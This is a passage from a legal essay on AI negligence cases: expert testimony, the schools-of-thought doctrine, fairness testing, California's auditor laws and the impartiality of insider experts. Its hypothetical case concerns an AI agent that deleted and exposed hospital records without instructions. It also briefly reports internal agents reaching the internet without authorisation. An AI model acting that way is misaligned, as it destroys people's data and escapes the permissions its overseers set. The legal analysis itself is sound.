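The supporters come from more than one camp. In 2023, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its signatories included LeCun, Narayanan and Andrew Ng, who are all sceptical of the more alarming predictions, and Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, who study the harms AI does to people now. The statement argued that openness supports independent research and public scrutiny, which matter greatly to ethics scholars, and makes it easier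 for new companies to enter the market, a common theme among optimists. The following March, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the US government to be very cautious before regulating the publication of open models.

On the other side, catastrophic-risk researchers worry that one irreversible release could help many people do serious harm, but not all of them oppose publication. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, which works on catastrophic risk, together with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. It permits full publication when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, limited or staged release when the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, and no release when the risk is higher. Their example is GLM-5.3, a Z.AI model that security partners examined before wider access and eventual publication of the weights. Z.AI therefore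 had an interest in presenting the release as responsible.

In this dispute, a court would do better to identify the people who support publishing comparable models under comparable conditions than to treat each camp as a school. Otherwise it might count optimists and ethics scholars as two separate bodies in favour of openness, even where they had signed the same statement, and then have to expel Concordia from the catastrophic-risk camp for accepting some releases. The 2023 statement would not be enough by itself, because someone can favour openness in general but think a particular release reckless, and the signatories admitted that they held different views on how developers should release open models.

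### Testing for unequal performance

A single accuracy figure can hide a serious failure. Suppose a program sorts hospital letters correctly 95% of the time for patients who write in English and 70% of the time for the rest. If 80% of patients write in English, its overall accuracy is 90%. To find such gaps, testers divide the test data by language, sex, skin colour or another relevant characteristic and measure the errors in each group.

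They then have to decide what counts as equal treatment. Suppose a program that flags patients who may be seriously ill is tested on two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 ill in one group and 100 in the other. In both groups, it catches 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones.

| | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 500 ill patients | 400 | 50 | 89% |
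| Group with 100 ill patients | 80 | 90 | 47% |

The error rates are identical, but a flag is much less likely to be correct in the second group. An ethics scholar who cares about error rates could call the program fair, while another who cares about how far the doctor can rely on a flag could call it unfair.

*Gender Shades* showed that this kind of test can find large differences. It is less clear how much the tests reduce unfair outcomes after release. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's recent work is about what researchers study, so it does not measure this effect. They found that papers engaging with the other field mentioned discrimination and related harms more often than disengaged papers (42% to 50% against 35%), but dealt less often with ways of measuring or reducing unfairness (18% to 25% against 30%). The individual differences were not statistically significant after correction for the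 number of comparisons.

Fairness testing therefore belongs more to the ethics field than to the safety field, though this result is partly due to the study's ethics papers coming from two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness. Low interest among safety researchers also does not mean that they reject fairness testing, since a researcher who never runs such a test may still think a hospital should insist on one. A developer that skipped the test could not show that a responsible body approved of the omission merely by pointing out that safety researchers usually study something else.

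### Where the divisions fall

| Practice | Recent evidence | Main disagreement | Does it follow the camps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release based on dangerous-capability evaluations | Results depend on test conditions, and tests miss some failures | Whether the tests are enough to justify a release | No |
| Safety training as the main safeguard | Resistance to attack has improved but is still unreliable | Whether other controls will work on much more capable systems | Little for present systems, more for future ones |
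| Publishing weights | Openness helps outside scrutiny, but the protections are immature and release is irreversible | How much control developers should keep | No, because optimists and ethics scholars often agree |
| Testing for unequal performance | Tests can find gaps that an average hides, but their effect on outcomes is less clear | Which measure of fairness to use and how much priority to give it | In who does the work, but not clearly in who approves of it |

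### Identifying a body of opinion method by method

Pennsylvania law contains a better approach than counting camps. In *Levine v. Rosen*, Justice Zappala (1992) considered a claim by a woman whose doctor had not detected her breast cancer. She accused him of ignoring a discoloured and inverted nipple and of failing to order annual mammograms.

The American Cancer Society recommended yearly mammograms for women over fifty, while a college of obstetricians and gynaecologists recommended only regular ones. The court accepted that a considerable number of respected doctors supported each policy. Everyone agreed that a change in the nipple called for further tests, so there were no rival schools on that point. The parties disagreed about whether the patient had told the doctor of the change. The trial judge had explained the schools-of-thought doctrine to the jury without saying which accusation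 it covered, and partly for that reason the state's Supreme Court agreed that there should be a new trial.

The lower court's opinion in *Levine v. Rosen* cites earlier cases about missed angina and missed pneumonia. In the angina case, the doctors agreed on how to treat the illness but not on whether the patient's symptoms revealed it, so the doctrine did not apply.

English judges are less free to draw this line. In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), a pathologist mistook a melanoma for an ulcer. *Marking the boundaries of Bolam* (Shires, 2017) explains that Mr Justice Kerr thought *Bolam* suited choices between treatments much better than disputes about whether a diagnosis was right. Binding authority still required him to apply it, subject to *Bolitho*. 1COR QMLR's *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust [2020] EWHC 158 (QB)* (2020) finds similar unease in a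 later judgment. The hospital's expert in *Muller* said that a generally competent pathologist might have missed the cancer, but his evidence failed because this was only his own view that the mistake was excusable. A, the developer's researcher, would likewise need to describe a practice that competent people accept, not just sympathise with colleagues who made an error.

In the running case, the hospital group might make three accusations. The first is that the developer ignored test logs in which the agent deleted files without instructions. If every expert agrees that this was a warning, no school of thought would excuse the developer for ignoring it. The second is that the developer ran no propensity evaluation. There could be two schools on this, provided that enough competent people release similar agents without one and can defend doing so. The third is that the agent could delete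 records without a person's approval. Here the developer would need experts who accept that arrangement for medical data.

A defence could exploit a weakness in this approach. Suppose some experts accept brief testing if a person approves every deletion, and others accept unsupervised deletion after months of testing. A developer that tested its agent briefly and let it delete records unsupervised could find support for each decision, although neither group would have released the agent. The judge should therefore also ask the experts whether they would accept the decisions together.

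How much support a method appears to have also depends on how it is described. Almost everyone would accept "testing before release", but hardly anyone will have published an opinion on one company's exact procedure. A fair description would include the feature that the claimant says made the release careless. Experts from other camps can still help here, because they may notice a risk that the method's supporters never considered.

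### What witness C can say about the tests

C, the AI ethics scholar, might tell the court that the developer should have compared the agent's performance across groups of patients. That may be good advice, but it helps the hospital group only if the test would have prevented the records from being deleted or published.

C can contribute more on whether the tests measured the right thing. Ethics scholars have long studied the difference between a system's score and what happens when people use it. C could point out that the developer tested what its agent was able to do, then treated the result as evidence of what the agent would do in a hospital. C can make that criticism without having trained a model. But to say that a particular propensity evaluation would have caught the problem, C would need experience with such tests or good evidence about how they perform.

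C might also say that the developer should have watched hospital staff use the agent before release. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that the AI safety field was not yet mature enough to accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation. Under a customary care standard, that remark would help the developer because it suggests that omitting such studies is normal. Under ordinary reasonable care, the jury could ask whether a short trial with dummy records would have been cheap and would probably have exposed the fault. C could explain what the trial should have looked for, and D, who evaluates models for a living, could say whether the agent would probably have shown the behaviour in the time available.

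## Who may testify as an expert on AI safety

Before C or D can comment on the agent's tests in court, the judge must accept them as experts on that subject. An ordinary witness may describe what she saw or did, but an expert may also give opinions, such as that a test was too short to reveal a fault. Nobody needs a licence to work on AI safety, so a judge cannot identify experts by checking a list of licence holders. California is creating a register of AI auditors, but it may not open until 2029 and will contain little information about how good they are.

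### What qualifies a witness

Under Rule 702, a witness may qualify as an expert through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", and any one of these can be enough. A mechanic who left school at sixteen may explain why a lorry's brakes failed if he has repaired enough brakes. The rule does not mention licences, doctorates or publications. Some states restrict who may testify against a doctor, often to members of the same speciality, but such laws would matter to an AI developer only if a court treated the developer as a professional.

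A witness who relies on experience must still explain her reasoning. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check the reliability of testimony from engineers and other practitioners as well as scientists. In the Tesla Autopilot case, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida said that such a witness must explain how her experience leads to her conclusion, why that experience is a sufficient basis for it, and how she applied her experience to the facts. An evaluator who said only that she had tested fifty models and could tell that this one was unsafe would meet none of these requirements.

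The common law is equally flexible about how a witness learned her subject. In *R v Silverlock* (1894), an English court accepted a solicitor's opinion on handwriting because he was skilled in the subject, although he had studied it outside his professional work.

A more recent case, *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), sets a stricter standard for the field of expertise itself. A home carer in Glasgow had slipped on ice, and the UK Supreme Court accepted evidence from a health and safety consultant about attachments that would have given her shoes a better grip. The court listed four considerations: whether the evidence will assist the court, whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and experience, whether the witness is impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge or experience supports the evidence.

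The last of these could cause more trouble for an AI safety expert than a missing degree. Opposing lawyers could quote researchers who call their own field preparadigmatic, then ask how such a field can contain reliable knowledge. The expert's best answer is to point to the knowledge behind the particular opinion, such as what engineers know about recording which files a program deletes.

### Stuart Russell in Musk v. Altman

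Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of turning a charity he had helped to found into a profit-making business. His expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell's testimony, and she ruled on 25 March in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell had offered four opinions:

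1. AI is a powerful technology that will transform society.
2. Unless people invest in understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider effects on social systems.
3. Companies and governments have strong reasons to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at almost everything) even though it is dangerous.
4. If nobody deals with these risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

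The judge found Russell qualified to discuss AI's power to transform society, its risks and the incentives behind it. He had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety. Local News Matters, which covered the pretrial hearing, reports that OpenAI did not dispute his academic credentials but argued that his opinions lacked adequate scientific authority and were simply his personal views.

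Russell had given no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices. The judge admitted his first two opinions anyway, because Musk argued that OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit, and the power and dangers of AI were directly related to that theory. She also saw no unfair prejudice to OpenAI, given that Musk had a for-profit AI company of his own. Presumably she thought testimony about the dangers of AI would reflect on his company too.

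OpenAI challenged the third opinion separately, saying that it rested on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge disagreed, because Russell had worked on AI safety policy, co-founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and cited the huge private investments in the technology. The judge relied on an earlier case in which forty years' experience in an industry was enough to support an expert's testimony.

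The judge excluded the fourth opinion. Russell had cited probabilities that artificial general intelligence would cause human extinction, and OpenAI complained that these were unsourced hearsay which he had not analysed himself. Musk's side confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt the figures. An expert may draw on other people's work, but the judge held that he cannot merely be a "conduit" for their statements. She added that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value. Rule 403 lets a federal judge exclude relevant evidence for that reason.

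It is not entirely clear whether Russell had his own estimate of the risk. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell had determined a risk of 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years. If the risk were the same each year and independent of earlier years, it would total about 10 to 26 percent over the decade, which helps explain why the lawyer feared that jurors would worry about their families. But Musk's lawyers, according to the same report, did not quantify the risk and cited industry leaders' estimates only to support the view that a risk existed. OpenAI's lawyer may therefore have attributed other people's estimates to Russell. The order is the better guide to the ruling, and in it the judge proceeded on the basis that Russell did not adopt any of the numbers he cited.

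If Russell had adopted a probability, he would have had to explain how he calculated it, and there is no standard method for doing that. He disowned the numbers instead, which left the court with other people's guesses.

The argument resumed on 30 April, after the trial had started. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, wanted the jury to hear about risks he called scientifically accepted, including extinction. The judge said that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible" but could not discuss extinction or catastrophe. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a broader instruction to both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity during the trial. The judge said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and added that a federal court might hold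 such a trial one day.

The judge objected in writing to unsupported probabilities, and her main oral objection was that the subject would distract from a dispute about a charity. Her rulings therefore do not establish that extinction is an unscientific subject. If an AI system had killed many people, or nearly done so, a judge would find it much harder to call testimony about catastrophe a distraction.

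The parts of the ruling that favoured Russell also need careful reading, because that was not a negligence case and the jury did not have to decide how a careful developer tests its models. The jury in the running case does have to decide this, so B, the professor, could not help the hospital group much with Russell's kind of evidence alone. B might explain why developers expect agents to do things nobody asked for, which would help show that the harm was foreseeable. But B would have to read this developer's test records to say that it tested too little.

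A judge may also revisit rulings like these. Gonzalez Rogers allowed either party to ask her to reconsider if the other "opens the door". She also left open the use of excluded evidence to attack a witness's credibility, after discussion with the court. If the developer's expert told the jury that no serious researcher worries about agents acting on their own, B might be allowed to respond with evidence the judge had excluded.

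### Missy Cummings in Benavides v. Tesla

Another federal judge let a safety expert say much more about a company's engineering. The victims of the Autopilot crash in Florida relied on Mary "Missy" Cummings. TTNews' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* describes her as an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former senior adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. Tesla did not challenge her qualifications but tried to exclude her opinions as unreliable. In June 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida admitted all four of her opinions on defects.

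| Cummings's opinion | What she relied on |
|---|---|
| Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it had not designed the system | The owner's manual, an admission by Tesla's expert, restrictions used by other car makers and a recommendation from federal crash investigators |
| Measuring the turning force on the steering wheel was a poor way to check that drivers were paying attention | Federal investigations and other manufacturers' use of facial recognition |
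| The car detected obstacles but neither warned the driver nor braked | Video from the car and the driver's testimony |
| Tesla did not warn or train drivers adequately | The driver's testimony, admissions by Tesla's experts, an internal Tesla survey and a national programme for teaching drivers about such systems |

Tesla objected to the first opinion because neither of two leading standards bodies had recommended limiting the system in that way. Judge Bloom replied that a product can be defective even if it meets industry standards. An expert in the running case could likewise argue for a propensity evaluation even if no standards body has called for one.

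Cummings could not say exactly how Tesla should have designed its warning and braking systems. This did not matter, because under Florida product law the victims could win by showing that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The hospital group is suing for negligence, so its experts would need to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken.

The victims' other expert, Alan Moore, was a board-certified forensic engineer, and Tesla accepted that he was qualified too. Like Cummings, he thought Tesla's training of drivers was inadequate, but the judge admitted Cummings's opinion and excluded his because he had not explained what drivers failed to learn, what Tesla should have taught them or what standard such training should meet. Moore had also criticised Tesla for selling cars with "beta" software, which is still under development, and said that this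 opinion needed no explanation. The judge excluded it as well, because Moore had not explained what Tesla meant by "beta" or why such software was more dangerous.

Yet the judge did not insist on formal research. Moore believed that the driver would have behaved better if Tesla had suspended inattentive drivers from Autopilot for a week. He relied partly on conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an empirical study although he had not properly recorded them. The judge agreed with Tesla that this was hardly a study. But Moore also had the car's logs, which showed that the driver had lost the use of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months and had usually restored it within minutes. Tesla had since introduced a similar suspension policy. So an expert's informal experience can support her opinion if she connects it to records of what happened in the case.

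Even a well-supported expert may be barred from saying some things in court. The judge barred Cummings from repeating some remarks from her pretrial questioning, calling them inflammatory and unhelpful. TTNews reports that when Cummings was asked at trial why Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, she said she believed it was "a way to sell more cars". This is more an opinion about motive than about engineering, and an AI safety expert would be wise to leave such conclusions to the jury. TTNews also reports that Musk called Cummings "extremely biased against Tesla" in 2021. An accusation like that, or a question about the size of Russell's fee, is usually a reason to trust an expert less, not to call her unqualified.

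*Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (Ta Nea, 2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the jury's $243 million verdict against Tesla. In September 2026 the victims' side defended the award before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) summarises their argument that the jury heard enough evidence that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash. In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, and it blamed the driver's recklessness, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). A reversal on that ground would mean that the victims had not proved what caused the crash, but the trial judge could still have been right to let Cummings testify.

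### Which experts can answer which questions

Gonzalez Rogers tied Russell's qualifications to particular subjects, and a judge in a negligence case should do the same. The label "AI safety expert" is too broad to be much use, because at least five kinds of knowledge could matter in a case like the hospital group's.

| Kind of knowledge | What the expert can help the court decide | What she may not know |
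|---|---|---|
| Training models | What safety training was meant to change, and what other training was feasible | Whether hospital staff could supervise the agent |
| Evaluating models | What the tests measured, what they missed and what another test would probably have found | How the model acquired the fault |
| Safety engineering | Whether permissions, approvals, backups or monitoring would have prevented the damage | Whether one training method works better than another |
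| Studying affected people | How people use the product, and which harms patients would suffer | Whether a technical test was well designed |
| Forecasting | How likely a kind of failure appeared before release | How to prevent it |

A safety engineer does not need to have trained a language model. She may have spent her career on aircraft or medical devices, studying what happens when one component fails and whether another will contain the damage. Cummings's first opinion about Tesla was a safety engineering opinion because it concerned the conditions in which the company allowed its system to operate. In the running case, a safety engineer could ask why one program had permission to delete the only copy of a record, but she would need an AI specialist's help to say how often the agent was likely to try.

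The person who trained the agent can explain why the developer chose certain examples for safety training and what a longer course of training would have cost. Her knowledge is most useful when the parties dispute whether the developer could have built the agent differently.

Forecasters are harder to assess. A weather forecaster has thousands of past predictions that a court can compare with the weather. Someone who forecasts AI incidents might have a shorter record of the same kind, and a judge could ask how often the events she gave a 20% chance happened. Nobody can have such a record for human extinction. A forecaster with a good score on near-term questions may still have useful views about the long term, but her score does not show that she is good at long-term forecasting.

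The hospital group only needs to know how likely it seemed, when the developer released the agent, that an agent with these permissions would destroy or publish data. Reports of earlier incidents and the developer's logs would help more with this than anyone's view of superintelligence.

One person may have several kinds of knowledge, but a party can also call more than one expert. Musk tried to stop OpenAI from calling three experts whose evidence he considered repetitive, but Gonzalez Rogers refused, saying that neither side could dictate how the other used its trial time. An English court would give the parties less freedom, because they need its permission for each expert. The hospital group might then have to choose between an evaluator and a safety engineer, depending on whether its main complaint was about the tests or the agent's permissions.

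### California's laws on AI auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two laws that may in time give courts better evidence of who is competent. The first requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). After that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit checks the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

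To register, an auditor must list the state laws under which it works and any relevant certifications it holds. It must also file its standard procedure, name the standards it applies, and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. It may redact trade secrets. The law requires the people on each audit to have the necessary knowledge and skills between them, including any specialised expertise, but it does not prescribe an examination, a degree or a minimum number of years in the field. The agency may add professional standards.

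The rules on independence are more detailed:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though it may accept reasonable payment for the audit.
- It may not audit its own work.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the audited company while it is going on.
- Nobody may work on the audit who, in the previous twelve months, had an important role at the company in the matter under audit.

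Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year afterwards. The final law omits this ban, so an auditor could join the company within a month of giving it a favourable report.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and competence rules by following their profession's standards, which also require competence. But a court should not assume that an accountancy licence shows skill in testing AI agents.

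The agency must state on the register that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state, so a lawyer who tells the jury that her witness is "registered by California" would be claiming too much. An audit's records could be more useful than the auditor's registration. Each report must describe the audit's limits, including any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. If an auditor later testifies, the other side can compare her testimony with what she wrote at the time.

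The second law sets a higher standard, at least in principle. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must begin work by 1 January 2028 on choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations". To be designated, an organisation must have "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the measurements and methods for doing so. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary and says these organisations will also need credible methods and independence from the companies they assess.

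The agency has yet to decide, with advice from working groups, what counts as demonstrated expertise. Courts could give designation a lot of weight if those groups ask for evidence that an organisation's past assessments were accurate, but much less if a list of well-known employees is enough.

Under an early draft of SB 813, a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its AI product, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption, so a favourable assessment is only one more piece of evidence.

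Neither law governs who may testify. D could probably assess the developer's agent on the hospital group's behalf without registering, because assessing whether the developer took ordinary care is not an audit of compliance with state law. D might have to register if the group also accused the developer of breaking a California AI statute and hired D to audit the developer's compliance.

### Whether witness D qualifies

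D's lack of a doctorate and peer-reviewed papers does not disqualify D, though the developer's lawyers will probably raise it first. Experience alone can satisfy Rule 702, and D may have plenty. If D has tested only chatbots, however, D would have to explain why that experience applies to agents. An English judge who followed *Silverlock* would also care more about D's skill than about how D acquired it.

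Paul Wazzan, another expert in *Musk v. Altman*, had a similar problem. He had estimated how much of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions, and OpenAI said he had not used an accepted method. The judge found this objection unpersuasive because the facts were so unusual and Silicon Valley start-ups are hard to value. She noted that Wazzan had drawn on the financial literature and on his academic and industry experience, which included investing in start-ups. Local News Matters reports that she had seemed doubtful at the hearing until she learned that he had funded companies for ten years. D could make the same sort of argument about tests for AI agents, which are too new to have a long-established method.

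D should be able to testify about what the developer's dangerous-capability evaluations measured and whether its staff ran them competently. D can also describe how other developers tested similar agents at the time, if D worked with those developers or has seen their records. But if confidentiality terms in D's contracts forbid describing those tests at all, the developer cannot check D's account, and the judge may refuse to let D rely on it.

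D's most valuable testimony would be that a propensity evaluation would probably have revealed the fault, but D would need to support this with more than a general statement of experience. The best evidence would come from running such a test on the version of the agent that the hospital used, with dummy records and the same permissions. If the agent deletes records in one run in 200, a test of 50 runs would have only about a 22% chance of catching the fault, while a test of 500 runs would have about a 92% chance. D would then have to persuade the court that careful developers would have run the longer test before they knew what to look for.

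An English court would also expect D to set out the range of opinion, including why some evaluators consider capability tests sufficient for an office agent. D's preprints and forum posts may help show what D knows, but they may not be evidence of anything else. Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts as hearsay.

On other subjects, D has no special standing. C is better placed to explain how publishing medical records affects patients. A safety engineer or database specialist should testify on whether the hospital's own controls were adequate, unless D has done that work too. Running evaluations does not make D an expert on the motives of the developer's managers, even if D believes they rushed the release to beat a competitor.

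## Experts who work for the defendant

D can learn a lot by testing the agent, but the developer's staff know things that no outsider can discover alone. They have seen unreleased versions, the examples used in safety training, the complete test logs and reports of earlier failures. They also have enough computing power to repeat a test thousands of times. A, the developer's safety researcher, may therefore be the best-informed witness in the case, but may also have the most to lose.

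### Why approval from insiders is weak evidence

The same imbalance exists across the industry. A small number of companies train the most capable models, and outsiders mostly see what those companies choose to show them. Bengio and his co-authors called for embedded auditors in their September 2026 paper, which they would hardly have needed to do if outsiders could already see inside the companies. When OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation, OpenAI would at first have held the fullest records of what happened.

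People who run a safety test for a living have reasons to think well of it, because their salaries, reputations and past decisions depend on it. If they would approve of the test whether or not it was done carefully, a court learns very little from their approval. But if the court ignores everyone who runs the test, it will hear only from people who know less about the test.

A court can learn much more from an insider's criticism than from an insider's praise. Suppose a company's evaluators would approve of its tests 95% of the time if the tests were adequate and 85% of the time if they were not. A judge who began with even odds should be only about 53% confident in the tests after hearing one evaluator approve. If the evaluator criticised the tests, the judge's confidence should fall to 25%, because such criticism is three times as likely when the tests are inadequate (15% versus 5%).

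Insiders sometimes speak against their employers' commercial interests. For example, the September 2026 paper, whose co-authors include OpenAI and Anthropic employees, treats a speed limit on AI progress as an option. But it discusses the whole industry, and a limit on every company need not put any one of them at a disadvantage. It would take more courage for an employee to tell a jury that her own company had released a product carelessly.

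### Employees may usually testify

Courts seldom exclude an expert merely because she works for one of the parties. The Supreme Court of Canada's *WBLI v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015), usually known as *White Burgess*, explains why. Shareholders had sued their company's former auditors after a second accounting firm's work revealed what the shareholders considered mistakes. They asked a partner in another office of the second firm to review the auditors' work, and she concluded that the auditors had failed in their professional duties. The auditors said she was not impartial, and a judge struck out her evidence. The Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to do so because nothing in the record showed that she was unable or unwilling to be fair.

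The court said an expert has a duty to give "fair, objective and non-partisan" evidence. Its test is whether she would give the same opinion if the other side had hired her. An expert normally satisfies the court by acknowledging this duty. The opposing party must then show a realistic concern that she can't or won't fulfil it. If that party succeeds, the party calling her must prove that she probably can and will. The judge should exclude her at this stage only in a very clear case, but may still decide later that her evidence would do the trial more harm than good.

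The judge looks at how strong the expert's connection to the case is and how it affects her, not at whether a reasonable observer would suspect bias. Working for one of the parties is usually not enough to exclude her. A direct financial interest in the result is more worrying, and so is a risk of professional liability if the court rejects her opinion. The court listed several earlier cases where judges had excluded experts, including one where 40% of the expert's pay depended on winning.

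Judges use this power. *How and When to Safeguard the Independence of the Expert* (Shadbolt, 2021) discusses four notable Ontario cases after *White Burgess* in which courts refused to admit expert evidence.

The Supreme Court of Canada also looked at the law in other countries. English courts take a similar approach. In *Factortame* (2002), Lord Phillips said that it is always desirable for an expert to have no interest in the outcome, but that having one does not automatically bar the expert from giving evidence. Australian courts generally treat partiality as a reason to give an expert's evidence less weight. American federal courts do the same, and even allow a party to testify as an expert in his own case.

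American judges can still let the jury hear about a witness's interests. In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk tried to keep out evidence about his own AI company, xAI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California declined to exclude it entirely, because Musk's credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue", but it barred a long inquiry into xAI's corporate documents. A lawyer could similarly ask A about shares in the developer without a long examination of the company's finances.

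### The disinterested-expert rule

Some American courts have been much stricter when a party has to prove that experts generally accept a new technique. In *People v. Kelly* (1976), a Supreme Court of California case, the prosecution used "voiceprints", which are graphs of recorded speech, to identify a man who had made threatening phone calls. Lieutenant Ernest Nash of the Michigan State Police compared the recordings and said that the defendant was the caller. He was also the only witness to say that experts considered the technique reliable.

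Nash had prepared or reviewed 180,000 voiceprints, and the court did not doubt his technical skill. But he ran a police voice-identification unit and had founded or joined four other organisations that promoted the technique. The court said he had "virtually built his career" on it and might be too closely identified with it to assess opposing views fairly. It also doubted that one witness could ever speak for a whole scientific community, or that a technician could report what scientists thought. Because of these three weaknesses together, the court held that the prosecution had not shown that the technique was accepted, and it reversed the conviction.

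*Kelly* therefore doesn't establish that an interested expert's testimony is useless. Nash was careful to claim only that people who used voiceprints trusted them, and he admitted that most of those people worked for government agencies. The court wanted to hear from a cross-section of scientists, including any who opposed the technique. A California judge who hears only from supporters can appoint her own expert.

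The Michigan Supreme Court's *People v. Barbara* (1977) applied a similar rule to polygraph tests. Polygraph work was a principal occupation of all six witnesses who testified about the tests' reliability. One had carried out more than 9,000 examinations. He roughly estimated that he could check only about 30% of them against later events, and said that more than 95% of those had proved consistent. Another had run 35,000 tests and knew of only six in which he had cleared a guilty person. The court held that this evidence showed the confidence of people in the polygraph business, not scientific acceptance.

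The figures also illustrate a problem with learning from experience. An examiner who clears a guilty person may never find out. Similarly, a developer that doesn't monitor its agents closely could sincerely but wrongly report that they almost never delete files without instructions.

Nine years later, in *People v. Young* (1986), the Michigan Supreme Court had to apply the rule to a very small field. A police detective in a murder case had tested dried bloodstains from the scene using electrophoresis, which separates proteins with an electric current. Hardly any scientists outside police agencies had worked with such stains. The court asked whether each expert's livelihood was "intimately connected" with the technique, and found that it was for the detective and the head of the FBI's blood laboratory, but not for two scientists from the University of California.

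Neither scientist was entirely neutral. One had led the project to develop a testing system for crime laboratories, left because he disliked the method that emerged, and later accused its developers of misrepresenting their results. The other had been a paid consultant to a crime laboratory. The court decided it had to tolerate some interest, because otherwise no one who understood the technique could testify.

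Because so few people had worked directly on evidence stains, the court also considered scientists who used electrophoresis for other purposes, such as genetics research. It thought they could judge the technique if given the information they lacked. The prosecution still failed to prove general acceptance. Its most experienced scientist had relied on his own unpublished observations and an unpublished study by the method's developer. The record contained no research on how soil or chemicals at a crime scene affected the results, and the court said independent studies were needed.

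A court could widen the relevant field for AI safety tests in the same way. Someone who tests medical software or network security may never have evaluated an AI agent, but she knows what a convincing test looks like. If an AI specialist explained how agents differ from ordinary software, she could say whether the developer's results justified its confidence. A company that had checked its evaluations only in its own unpublished work would be open to the same criticism as the prosecution in *Young*.

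Justice Boyle dissented in *People v. Young*, joined by Justice Riley. She thought that requiring disinterested experts would create insurmountable obstacles to forensic evidence and needlessly exclude the people who knew most about it. In *People v. Gistover* (1991), the Michigan Court of Appeals called the court in *Young* "sharply divided". It also noted that Michigan judges had accepted a simpler version of the blood test, which examined one protein system at a time, so the strict rule did not keep out every form of the technique.

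Lawyers have found the rule hard to satisfy. *Novel Scientific or Medical Evidence* (2004), an article in the *Michigan Bar Journal*, lists experts whom courts rejected as unqualified or not impartial. They include a government employee whose full-time job involved the procedure and a board member of an organisation that strongly promoted it. By that standard, A, the developer's witness, could not help to prove that experts accept the developer's evaluations. Applied strictly, the rule could also exclude D, the hospital group's best witness, because D evaluates models for a living.

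### What remains of the rule in Michigan

Michigan has since replaced the evidence rule these cases relied on. *DNA Typing and Other Forensic Evidence Issues* (Bretz and Satawa, 2005) reports that critics thought the old rule was too conservative and excluded relevant evidence. The current rule, which appears in Michigan Courts' *Expert Witnesses and Scientific Evidence*, closely follows federal Rule 702.

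However, a statute on lawsuits over death, personal injury and property damage still contains the requirement of disinterested experts. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Scientific or expert opinion or evidence; admissibility* (1995), a court may admit a "novel methodology" only if it has gained general scientific acceptance among "impartial and disinterested experts in the field". Yet the same statute requires judges to consider an opinion's acceptance in the "relevant expert community", which it defines as knowledgeable people who are "gainfully employed applying that knowledge on the free market".

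Different witnesses fit these provisions. A commercial evaluator clearly belongs to the second group but may not be disinterested enough for the first. B, the university professor, might count as disinterested but, to join the second group, would have to argue that academic work is employment on the free market. A judge would need both kinds of expert or would have to read one of the definitions generously.

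The statute would apply to the running case only if losing or exposing the hospital's records counted as an injury to a person or property. If it did apply, and the developer offered its test results as scientific proof that the agent was unlikely to delete records, the hospital group could object that the evaluation was a novel method without disinterested support. That objection would be much weaker if the developer offered the results only to show what its managers knew when they approved the release.

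The same distinction limits the use of *Kelly* and the older Michigan cases. Those cases concern techniques that a party wants to use as proof in court, whereas a responsible-body defence concerns a technique the defendant used before anyone sued. *Bolam* does not require the supporting experts to be financially independent of the practice, and such a requirement would be strange because most surgeons earn their living from surgery. A judge can still use the reasoning in *Kelly* when deciding how much a practitioner's support proves.

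### When nearly every expert has a stake

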